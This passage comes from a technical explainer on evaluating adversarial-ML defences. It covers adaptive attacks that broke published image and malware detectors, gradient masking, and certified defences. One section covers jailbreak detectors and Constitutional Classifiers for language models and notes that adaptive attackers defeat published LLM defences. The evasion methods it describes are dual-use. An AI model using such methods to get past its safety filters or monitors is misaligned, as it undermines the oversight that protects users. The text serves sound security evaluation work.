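At a 1% false positive rate, A can flag at most 10 legitimate prompts. Staying within that limit requires a threshold above every attack's score, so A catches none of the attacks.

A detector with a 1% false-positive rate can still raise too many false alarms. If it catches half of all attacks, and a service receives a million legitimate prompts and 100 attacks a day, it raises about 10,000 false alarms and catches about 50 attacks, so only about one alarm in 200 is real. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at 1% false positives. In the spam experiment, Biggio and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve only over false-positive rates up to 10%.

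Real detectors show the same gap. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal signals, along with a simple check for improbable strings of text. They used 12 families of published jailbreaks on four models. The results for one model, Llama-3, averaged over the 12 families, were:

| Detector | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% false positives |
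|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 17.4% | 74.2% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 20.0% | 64.6% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Improbable text | 0.595 | 16.0% | 23.3% |

MTK has the highest AUROC of the five detectors, and the check for improbable text scores only slightly better than guessing. At a 1% false positive rate, the two catch almost the same share of attacks. The linear probe's 41.6% was the highest result for any internal detector on any of the four models. Tehabsim and colleagues warn against reading the comparison as a ranking, because they had to adapt some of the detectors.

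The averages hide large differences between attack families. One family, SAA, adds a specially chosen suffix to a request. On another model, Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts when it flagged 5.4% of legitimate prompts, and every SAA prompt when it flagged 7.6% of legitimate prompts. The scores of the SAA prompts all lay close together, like those of the attacks that detector A misses.

The stated false-positive rate may also be wrong for real users. Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold to flag 5% of a curated collection of instructions, then applied it to prompts from real chatbot users. MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of those prompts, depending on the model. Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the rate on Llama-2 back to about 5%, but the average share of attacks caught fell from 96.5% to 57.0%.

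How well a detector catches a particular family of attacks can depend on the examples it uses for comparison. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of harmless and malicious examples. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of its 800 malicious examples with prompts shaped like SAA attacks, detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and SAA detection also fell slightly.

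All these figures come from attackers who submitted published jailbreaks without trying to evade the detectors. An attacker who did try could only do better.

### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack can prove that a classifier is vulnerable by finding an input that fools it, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no such input exists. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov tested their detector of malicious PDF files with the most aggressive evasion strategy they could think of, and only 0.025% of the files got through. They suspected that the detector's complicated, nonlinear boundary protected it. According to Biggio and Roli, the strategy suited linear classifiers and was too simple for a nonlinear one. Šrndić and Laskov later used gradient descent to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

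Trying several attacks helps, provided that the experimenter combines them correctly. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on images 1 to 50 out of 100, and another fools it on images 51 to 90. Accuracy is 50% under the first attack and 60% under the second, but only 10% of the images withstand both. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, therefore recommends using the best attack for each image. For a set of attacks $A$ and $n$ images with true classes $y_i$, this gives

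$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a\in A}\mathbf 1[f(a(x_i))=y_i]\;\le\;\min_{a\in A}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[f(a(x_i))=y_i],$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. The right-hand side is the accuracy under the best single attack, which can be much too optimistic.

Testing a defence against more attacks is of little use if none of them takes the defence into account. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the attacker has seen the complete defence, using that knowledge in any way the threat model allows. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker may adapt the attack again.

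### Ten broken detectors

Carlini and Wagner showed how much an attacker's knowledge can matter by testing ten methods for detecting adversarial images, taken from seven papers. They attacked each method with up to three levels of knowledge. The weakest attacker didn't know there was a detector, the second knew the method but not the trained detector, and the strongest knew everything about the detector. The images came from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

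Six of the ten methods were much less effective than their inventors had believed even when the attacker was unaware of them. The fully informed attacker evaded all ten. The table gives results on MNIST for three of the methods, where the average change needed to fool an unprotected network had an $L_2$ size of 2.05:

| Method | Detected when attacker is unaware | Success of informed attacker | Average change |
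|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | 98.5% | 100% | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | 98% | 100% | 2.31 |
| Random changes to the network | 75% | 98% | 3.68 |

To evade the separate detector, the attacker combined both networks into a single classifier. If $Z_i$ is the original network's score for class $i$ and the detector flags an image when its own score $D$ is positive, the combined classifier has one extra class with the score

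$$Z_{N+1}(x)=(D(x)+1)\cdot\max_i Z_i(x).$$

Suppose the highest ordinary score is 10. If $D=0.3$, the extra class scores 13, so the combined classifier labels the image adversarial. If $D=-0.3$, the extra class scores only 7, and the image is assigned to the ordinary class that scored 10. When that ordinary class is wrong, the original classifier has mislabelled the image and the detector has missed it. Carlini and Wagner could therefore use their existing attack to search for an image that the combined classifier assigns to a wrong ordinary class.

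Another method relied on the observation that adversarial images use the least important principal components more than natural images do. In MNIST, this difference is an accident of the data, because these components consist mainly of pixels near the border, which are almost always black. Ordinary attacks brighten these pixels slightly, but an attacker who knows about the method can leave them unchanged. On CIFAR-10, there was no detectable difference between natural and adversarial images.

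The detection method that was hardest to evade runs an image through the network 30 times, switching off a random selection of neurons each time, and flags the image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first tried the attack that uses an extra class, and the method detected 60% of their adversarial images. If they had stopped there, the method would have looked fairly robust against an attacker who knew everything about it.

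The attackers looked for the reason their attack had failed. The detector measured variation in the network's probabilities, which range over several orders of magnitude, so gradient descent worked badly. They then fixed the random choices in several copies of the network and searched for an image that fooled all of the copies at once. The detection rate fell to 2%. The defence did force the changes to CIFAR-10 images to be about five times as large as before, but they were still too small to see.

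The attacker didn't need the defended network's exact parameters. In one test, Carlini and Wagner made adversarial images using a network trained on half of the data, then submitted them to a defended network trained on the other half. The images succeeded 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those needed to attack an undefended network in the same way.

### Defences that hide the gradient

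Some defences stop gradient attacks without moving the decision boundary farther from the input. Researchers call this gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest 10 before classifying an image. Raising a pixel from 100 to 101 has no effect, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it has no direction to move in. But the defence rounds 106 to 110, so raising the pixel to 106 may still change the classifier's answer.

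An attacker can get round this by running the real defence but pretending, when computing the gradient, that the rounding step isn't there. The resulting direction is only approximate but often good enough. If the defence behaves randomly, the attacker can average the gradient over $n$ random draws $r_1,\dots,r_n$:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_r[f_r(x)]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_x f_{r_i}(x).$$

A third option is a decision-based attack, which needs no gradient. If it does better than a white-box attack, the white-box attack isn't working properly.

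Some researchers have hidden gradients on purpose. k-Winners-Take-All, a defence from 2020, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and its gradient is of little use. The next large study of this kind included this defence.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

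Almost none of the defences published by 2017 came with an adaptive test. By 2018 about a third did, and by 2020 nearly all. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested whether defences evaluated this way were robust. They chose 13 that leading conferences had accepted, each illustrating a different idea. Their attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13, and most of the defences added no robustness. The researchers behind 12 of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those behind the other one didn't reply.

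Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. They conclude that the problem lay in how researchers tested their defences. Many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without considering how to change it for the new one.

One common mistake was to optimise a quantity that didn't correspond to success. An attacker who has to fool both a classifier and a detector might give each a penalty, positive if the attack fails and negative if it succeeds, and minimise the sum. Take two candidate images with these invented penalties:

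| Candidate | Classifier penalty | Detector penalty | Sum | Larger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −9 | +2 | −7 | +2 |
| Second | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Only the second image fools both, but the first has the lower sum, so even a perfect search for the lowest sum would return the wrong image. Minimising the larger of the two penalties fixes this, because the larger penalty is negative only when both parts of the attack succeed.

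Another technique makes the detector's measurements uninformative. The attacker alters an image until its representation at some inner layer of the network nearly matches that of a natural image from another class. A detector that uses that layer then has little basis for telling the two images apart.

Weak attacks also weaken defences that use them in training. Several papers had combined a new defence with adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training often fails to find adversarial images, the network doesn't learn to resist stronger attacks.

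### Steps of a sound evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues insist that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each has to fit the defence. The work nevertheless follows a pattern:

1. Fix the defence and state what the attacker knows and may change.
2. Study the paper and the code, and form hypotheses about why the defence might fail.
3. Attack the whole system with ordinary gradient descent, including any step that processes the input. If the system has many parts, find out which ones matter.
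4. Choose a quantity to optimise that is easy to improve and that reliably indicates success.
5. Try other search methods, including those that need no gradient, with enough steps and repetitions.
6. When an attack fails, find out why and revise it.
7. Report the best attack on each input and, for a detector, the false-positive rate as well. If the defence has changed in the meantime, start again.

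The last step resembles testing on fresh data in ordinary machine learning, because a defender who keeps adjusting a system until it survives one attack has in effect trained on that attack.

### Two detectors from 2026

*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) presents two detectors for attacks on a system that learns to reconstruct normal network traffic and treats badly reconstructed traffic as malicious. An existing attack, PANDA, evades this system by adjusting the times between packets. The first detector flags traffic if too much of the reconstruction error comes from these times. In a test with 39,058 clean and 39,058 attacked samples, it raised two false alarms and missed 111 attacks, a detection rate of 99.7%.

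Bunzel and Siwakoti assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detectors, and leave adaptive attacks to future work. They acknowledge that an attacker who altered other parts of the packets might evade detection. They also used a weak attack, which takes a single step in the direction of the gradient and worked less well once the step exceeded a certain size.

Another problem with the 99.7% is that the first detector examined altered data in the computer's memory, not traffic that anyone could send. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the altered traffic as packets, rounding the times largely undid the attack, and the original system's scores nearly recovered. The second detector worked on saved packets and caught 98.6% of them, but most of that traffic would probably no longer have evaded the original system. Pooling the results also hides some failures. For one smart light bulb, the first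 detector caught only 28% and 24% of two types of attack.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, report much less flattering figures from a much harder test. They leave an image classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, on images designed to fool both. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives too little probability to the class that the classifier has chosen. They then attacked the whole system, and attacked four older types of detector in the same way. The table gives the share of images that fooled the classifier and also got past the detector, with thresholds that rejected about 5% of clean images:

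| Image collection | Verifier, $L_\infty$ attack | Verifier, $L_2$ attack | Best older detector, $L_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 56.9% | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 51.3% | 37.6% | 99.7% |

The verifier detects $L_\infty$ attacks clearly better than the older detectors do, but it still misses more than half of them. It fails against $L_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10 partly because those attacks had a larger budget. The $L_\infty$ limit of 8 brightness levels allows an $L_2$ distance of at most about 1.7, while the $L_2$ attack could go up to 3.0.

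Vashagh and Razavi-Far also removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered. When the verifier wasn't trained against adaptive attacks, it let 99.8% of the CIFAR-10 attacks through. The activation patterns that gave the method its name made detection slightly worse, as 57.2% of attacks got through with them and 51.1% without them. However, the patterns improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images. These results are more informative about security than the 99.7%, because Vashagh and Razavi-Far gave the attacker a fair chance.

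### What a good detector would imply

Detecting adversarial images in order to reject them is closely related to classifying them correctly. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022), Florian Tramèr proved that a detector that works for changes up to a distance $\varepsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that works for changes up to $\varepsilon/2$.

Suppose that, for 95% of images, a system accepts the original and labels it correctly. Suppose also that it either rejects or correctly labels every version within $\varepsilon$. The new classifier handles an image $z$ as follows:

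1. Search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ for one that the detector accepts.
2. Return the label that the system gives to this image.

If an attacker made $z$ by changing one of these originals $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$, the search can't come up empty, because $x$ itself is in range. Whatever image $u$ it finds is close enough to $x$, since

$$d(u,x)\le d(u,z)+d(z,x)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon.$$

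The detector accepts $u$, so the label assigned to $u$ must be correct. The new classifier therefore labels 95% of images correctly under any change up to $\varepsilon/2$.

The search would take far too long to produce a practical classifier, but the argument can be used to check claims about detectors. A claim of 95% robust detection on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 16 brightness levels implies that a classifier with 95% accuracy under changes of up to 8 levels exists. The best result for that problem in 2024 was about 74%. The claim could still be true, because a classifier with unlimited computing time might outperform any practical one, but it is more likely that the detector was tested with a weak attack. Tramèr found that the claims for most of the published detectors he examined implied similarly implausible classifiers.

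The verifier passes this check. At 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10, the classifier labels about 93% of clean images correctly, and the system stops about 43% of attacks. These results imply a classifier with roughly 40% accuracy at 4 levels, which is unremarkable.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The figure of 74% comes from AutoAttack, a standard test that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. It runs four attacks, three that use gradients and one that uses only the classifier's scores, and counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four. The experimenter doesn't have to tune any of the attacks, which removes a common cause of weak results.

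RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues started in the same year, uses AutoAttack to compare image classifiers. Its best-known ranking covers CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% accuracy on attacked images in this ranking, and about 94% on unaltered ones. They also estimated that people would get only about 90% of the attacked images right, because some of the changes alter what an image shows.

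A fixed set of attacks can't replace an adaptive test. RobustBench therefore ranks only the kinds of defence that AutoAttack can test reasonably well, and leaves out those that behave randomly or have zero gradients. AutoAttack also doesn't account for a separate detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far used it only to produce candidate images, which they then refined against their verifier. A leaderboard score is an upper limit on accuracy under the best possible attack, and it applies only to one norm bound.

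### Filters for language models

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a jailbreak filter for language models, with one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Its developers wrote a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution, and had a language model generate training examples from it. In their automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. The filter increased the refusal rate in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

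The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), uses a light classifier to check all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second classifier, which needs more computation and reads the prompt and answer together. Anthropic reports that this reduced computation by a factor of 40 compared with running its full classifier on everything, and that the system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. For a million harmless prompts, that would be about 500 refusals, compared with 10,000 at the 1% rate in the test of internal detectors.

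The developer made these measurements itself. The 4.4% is an average over generated prompts, but a determined attacker would concentrate on the prompts that still work. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that published defences for language models did far worse under adaptive testing than in their original evaluations.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, a 2025 paper by Rando, Zhang and colleagues, argues that testing defences is harder for language models than for image classifiers. Success is clearly defined for an image attack within a norm bound, yet researchers still took years to test defences against such attacks properly. An attacker can write almost anything to a language model, and whether the answer is harmful is a matter of judgement. Gradient methods also work less well on text, so a failed automatic attack is even weaker evidence of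 robustness than it is for images.

Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 answers from their own experiment that an automatic judge had classified as harmful, and found that only three gave help that someone could use to cause harm. They therefore treat their detection rates as the share of attack prompts caught, not as a measure of how much harm a detector prevents.

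## What can be proved for the defender and for the attacker

Testing shows how a classifier fares against the attacks somebody tried, while a proof can cover every attack in an allowed set, including those nobody has thought of. The proof applies to real attackers only if the allowed set matches what they can do. Some proofs help the defender by guaranteeing that certain changes can't move an input out of the protected region. Others favor the attacker, showing that under certain conditions no detector can defend its region.

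### Classifiers that added content cannot fool

The spammer who gets past the toy filter by adding "thesis" and "meeting" relies on the negative weights of those words. In a monotone classifier, adding content can never lower the score. If $x \le x'$ means that no feature is larger in $x$ than in $x'$, the classifier is monotone when

$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x').$$

If increasing a feature never lowers a classifier's maliciousness score, an attacker who can only increase features can't get a flagged input past it. This holds for any number of increases, even if the attacker knows every weight.

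Setting the three negative weights to zero makes the toy filter monotone. The spam message with "free", "winner" and "click" still scores 9, but the spammer now has to delete selling words. At the costs assumed earlier, the lowest-cost evasion is to remove "winner" and "click", which brings the score to 4. The cost of evasion rises from 2 to 5, so a spammer who gains 3.5 from a delivery gives up.

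This change also hurts legitimate senders. The colleague's message with "free", "click" and "meeting" now scores 6 instead of 4, so the filter blocks it. The filter flags 32 of the 64 word combinations, up from 12. The owner could raise the threshold to 6 to let the colleague's message through, but then the spammer only has to remove "winner", which costs 2 again.

No choice of weights avoids this conflict. The colleague's message contains both "free" and "click", so every monotone filter that blocks a spam message with only those two words also blocks the colleague's. The original filter could separate the two messages because it treated "meeting" as evidence that a message was legitimate, and the spammer exploits that same rule.

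Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, applied the idea to Windows programs. They first sorted the features by the direction in which an attacker can easily change them. Malware authors can easily import library functions they don't need, but can't easily drop those they use. Anyone can strip a digital signature from a program, but few malware authors can get one from Microsoft, so the feature used is the absence of a trusted signature. Incer and colleagues turned counts into yes-or-no features, such as whether a program opens at least 32 files. They discarded features that attackers can change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, and kept about 100,000 of the original 200,000.

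Incer and colleagues trained on older scans from a collection of 1.1 million programs and tested on newer ones. Averaged over five dates, the monotone classifier detected 61.9% of malware with a 1.0% false positive rate, while an ordinary classifier with all the features detected 74.6% with a 0.9% rate. They call this difference of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". It combines the effects of monotonicity and having fewer features, so it doesn't show how much each affects detection on its own.

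An owner can recover most of the loss by running the monotone classifier alongside an ordinary one and flagging a program if either does. One such pair detected 73% of malware with 1.1% false positives. The monotone classifier caught 56% of the malware, and adding content cannot hide those programs. Only the ordinary classifier caught the other 17%, so an attacker may be able to modify those programs to evade detection.

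The guarantee depends on correctly identifying which features are hard to remove. A malware author who replaces an imported function with their own code has removed a feature that was assumed to be hard to remove. Microsoft, which credits Incer and colleagues with the proposal, also notes that evading a monotone model requires removing malicious features. Incer and colleagues aim to make evasion harder, not impossible.

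Monotonicity also does not help with malware that the classifier never recognised. The version trained on scans up to March 2013 detected 57% of malware from the following period. Among programs from June 2014, it detected 44% of the malware and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the legitimate ones.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) proves that every robust classifier is monotone after suitable processing of its features. If a detector's "malicious" verdict survives everything the attacker is allowed to do, that verdict can be used as the only feature. The attacker can never change it from 1 to 0, so the feature can only increase, and a classifier that repeats it is monotone.

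This shows that such features exist but doesn't show how to find useful ones. Gimenez and colleagues propose a method that learns the processing and the monotone classifier together. Many common features don't qualify without processing. A histogram of a program's contents, for example, records the share of each kind of content, so adding one kind lowers the share of all the others.

### A monotone detector for Android

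Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, try to make a detector secure with less loss of performance by changing how it combines its evidence. DREBIN, the Android detector that Pierazzi and colleagues attacked, describes an app by a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests. Such detectors usually recognise only a fixed vocabulary, often 10,000 strings, and add up a weight or a list of numbers for each string present. They therefore ignore new strings, and harmless strings can cancel out malicious ones. In Herzog and colleagues' data, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never occurred in the training year.

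Their detector, MalSets, works in three steps:

1. A general-purpose text encoder turns every string in the app into a list of numbers, whether or not the string occurred in training. A small neural network converts that list into 200 values, $\phi_1(s),\dots,\phi_{200}(s)$.
2. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps only the largest value that any string in the app produces.
3. It adds up these maxima with weights that can't be negative.

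For an app with the set of strings $S$, the score is

$$f(S)=b+\sum_{j=1}^{200} w_j \max_{s\in S}\phi_j(s), \qquad w_j\ge 0.$$

Adding strings can raise a maximum but can't lower it. Suppose there are two positions. A string for sending text messages produces 0.9 and 0.1, and one for reading contacts produces 0.3 and 0.6. The maxima are 0.9 and 0.6, and adding a harmless string with the values 0.2 and 0.4 changes neither. The last step depends on the restriction on the weights, because with a negative weight an attacker could lower the score by raising a maximum.

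The experiments used 224,965 apps that appeared on Google Play from 2021 to 2024. Each detector trained on the first year, and every month after that it received correct labels for the 400 new apps it had classified with the least confidence. Herzog and colleagues report results for the 30 months from July 2022 in three settings. The first has no attacker. In the second, five kinds of attacker disguise detected malware each month, but the disguised apps never enter the training data. In the third, the disguised apps do enter it, and the attacker either stops once an app passes or continues until the detector's confidence is too high for the app to be selected for labelling.

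An attacker could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. The table shows results for the strongest attacker, who has full knowledge of the detector. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 100 for a perfect detector.

| Detector | F1, no attack | Attack success over 30 months | F1, disguised apps in training (attacker stops / continues) |
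|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 30.5 | 100% | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Sec-SVM | 26.9 | 100% | 5.5 / 3.4 |
| DRMD, best of 12 earlier detectors without attack | 43.6 | 100% | 32.3 / 34.1 |
| Monotone decision trees, adapted from Incer and colleagues | 23.9 | 0% | 23.9 / 23.9 |
| MalSets with unrestricted final weights | 48.1 | 96.5% | 36.7 / 30.3 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 38.4 / 38.4 |

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) introduced Sec-SVM, the hardened version of DREBIN, in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* They reported that it beat other secure methods and detected only slightly less malware when not under attack. But it has no guarantee, and adding 100 pieces of code was always enough to evade it. The attacks also don't require much knowledge. A blind attacker who added harmless code at random evaded the detectors that had no guarantee 62% of the time on average.

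The zeros follow from the mathematics, so the experiment mainly measures how much the guarantee lowers performance. Restricting the final weights lowers F1 from 48.1 to 38.4, a drop of about 20%, compared with 37% for the monotone trees relative to their unrestricted version. Without an attack, MalSets also does better than 10 of the 12 earlier detectors.

MalSets isn't clearly the better choice for every owner. When disguised apps entered the training data and the attacker stopped early, the unrestricted version's F1 recovered to 36.7. That is only 1.7 points below MalSets, and results vary by about that much between training runs. If the owner never sees disguised apps labelled correctly, the unrestricted version's F1 falls to 2.3, and the guarantee matters far more.

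The text encoder reduces the conflict between the spam and the colleague's message. If a monotone detector flags a malware sample, it must also flag every harmless app that contains all of the sample's visible features. Herzog and colleagues found that this problem affects 32% of malware when the detector has a vocabulary of 10,000 strings, 14% when it has 100,000, and 3% when it reads every string.

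The premise that attackers only add features is now the weakest part of the case for monotone detectors. Herzog and colleagues say that attackers can feasibly remove or obfuscate features, citing work as recent as 2026, but they leave both out of their threat model. Later they call removing malicious features without breaking the malware an open problem. Whether or not removal is feasible, the zeros apply only to attackers who only add features.

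### Adding noise to get a guarantee

Image attackers can make pixels brighter or darker, so monotonicity doesn't help against them. Randomised smoothing instead gives a guarantee against changes in any direction, up to a limited size. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a new classifier $g$ from any classifier $f$. To classify an input $x$, $g$ runs $f$ on many copies of $x$, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every pixel, and returns the class that $f$ gives most often.

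Suppose there are two classes, and $f$ flags the noisy versions of $x$ with probability $p > 1/2$. An attacker changes $x$ to $x+\delta$. To find out how large $\delta$ can be before $g$ might change its answer, Cohen and colleagues consider the worst classifier $f$ that is consistent with $p$:

1. Moving $x$ by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy versions in the same direction. Points ahead of $x$ become more likely and points behind it less likely.
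2. The worst $f$ therefore flags the points that lose the most probability, which are those furthest behind. Its boundary is flat and at right angles to $\delta$.
3. The flagged side must have probability $p$ before the attack, so the boundary lies a distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ ahead of $x$. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.
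4. After the attack, the centre of the cloud is closer to the boundary by $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$. The probability of flagging falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This probability stays above 1/2, so $g$ keeps flagging the input, as long as

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33, so $R$ is about 1.16. After a change of size 1, $f$ still flags at least 63% of the noisy versions, but after a change of size 1.2 it might flag only 47%.

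The proof makes no assumption about $f$, so it applies to neural networks of any size. Nobody could prove a larger radius from $p$ alone, because a classifier with the flat boundary in step 2 is consistent with $p$ and fails just beyond $R$.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound from samples. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds for one photograph, and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. If all 100,000 copies receive the same class, the bound on $p$ is about 0.99993, so no certified radius can exceed about $3.8\sigma$.

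On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best settings gave these results:

| $L_2$ radius | Correct, with a certificate for this radius | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1 lets an attacker change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels each. Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which makes the images harder to classify, so the values in the last column fall.

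The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can make larger changes, such as a person wearing printed glasses. It is also a poor fit for inputs that change in whole units. The toy spam message lies 0.76 from the boundary, and for a linear classifier smoothing certifies exactly that distance. Adding or removing one word is a change of size 1, so the certificate doesn't cover it, although no single-word change would get the message past the filter. The certificate can also guarantee that the classifier keeps its answer after a change that makes the answer wrong, as with the proof for handwritten digits discussed earlier.

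Smoothing also creates a problem for a guard, because the practical version of $g$ abstains when the votes are nearly even. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can force frequent abstentions with changes slightly smaller than $R$. If the owner lets these inputs through, the attacker has evaded the guard without breaking the guarantee, but blocking them also blocks legitimate inputs with close votes.

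### Certificates for one side of the boundary

A spam filter's owner needs a guarantee that small changes to a spam message won't get it classified as legitimate. The reverse guarantee matters less, because few people want their own legitimate mail blocked. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) therefore certifies only the class that attackers try to leave, which makes the certificates simpler and faster to compute.

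Their classifier flags an input when $g(x)>0$, where $g$ is a convex function, one that curves upwards like a bowl. A convex function never falls below any of its tangent planes:

$$g(x+\delta)\ \ge\ g(x)+\nabla g(x)\cdot\delta .$$

In the worst case, the attacker moves straight down the slope. The input stays flagged if

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \frac{g(x)}{\lVert\nabla g(x)\rVert_2}.$$

For other norms, the denominator is the dual norm of the gradient. For the $L_1$ norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, this is the gradient's largest entry in absolute value. Pfrommer and colleagues can also transform the input before applying $g$, which lets the classifier represent more complicated regions. They then divide the radius by the largest factor by which the transformation can stretch a distance.

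For example, the anomaly detector $g(x)=x_1^2+x_2^2-1$ accepts everything inside a circle of radius 1. At the point $(3,0)$, $g$ is 8 and the gradient has length 6, so the certificate covers changes smaller than $8/6 \approx 1.33$. The true distance to the circle is 2, so the certificate is valid but conservative.

The same inequality doesn't protect an accepted input, because it only limits how low $g$ can fall, and an attacker who wants to frame someone has to raise $g$. The owner therefore has to know in advance whether attackers will try to raise or lower $g$. At the gate with staff photographs and a watch list, the staff check needs certificates for faces that don't match, while the watch-list check needs them for faces that do.

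One test used images of malware files, with one pixel per byte. An $L_1$ certificate of radius $r$ covers any change to at most $r$ bytes. The radii were about 100 times as large as those from smoothing, and each took 0.003 seconds to compute instead of almost two minutes. However, the task was to recognise one malware family in a collection of malware, which is easier than separating malware from harmless programs. Pfrommer and colleagues also doubt that the result has immediate practical value, since reordering unrelated instructions changes many bytes without changing what the program does.

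Convex classifiers are still hard to train. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that a convex classifier can fit the cat and dog photographs in CIFAR-10 perfectly, but the one they trained without the transformation classified only 73.4% of its training images correctly.

### When human and machine text overlap

The proofs for the attacker concern detectors of machine-made content. An attacker who passes off generated text as human writing wants to move it out of the region that a detector labels as machine-written. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) argues that no detector can reliably tell generated text from human writing once machines write enough like people.

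The argument uses the total variation distance between two kinds of text, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the two kinds have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. The steps are:

1. A detector with a fixed threshold flags some set of texts. Its detection rate is the probability of that set under machine text, and its false-positive rate is the probability under human text.
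2. These two probabilities differ by at most the total variation distance $V$. The detection rate is therefore at most the false-positive rate plus $V$.
3. This limit holds at every threshold, so it also limits the area under the detector's curve:

$$\text{AUROC}\ \le\ \frac12+V-\frac{V^2}{2}.$$

4. As language models improve, their text becomes more like human text and $V$ shrinks. A paraphrasing program can reduce it further.
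5. The best possible detector therefore approaches random guessing.

With $V=0.2$, the area is at most 0.68. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate can catch at most 21% of machine texts.

An example shows where 0.68 comes from. Suppose 20% of machine texts contain something that no person writes, 20% of human texts contain something that no machine writes, and the rest are indistinguishable. Given one text of each kind, a detector has to guess only if neither contains a giveaway. That happens in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases. The guess is wrong in half of those, or 32% of all cases, so the detector ranks the pair correctly 68% of the time.

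Steps 1 to 3 are mathematics and hold for any detector, however much computing power it has. This makes the bound stronger than Tramèr's reduction from detection to classification, which may produce a classifier too slow to run. The rest of the argument depends on step 4, a claim about language models. Sadasivan and colleagues supported it with estimates for the GPT-2 family, in which larger models produced text closer to human text.

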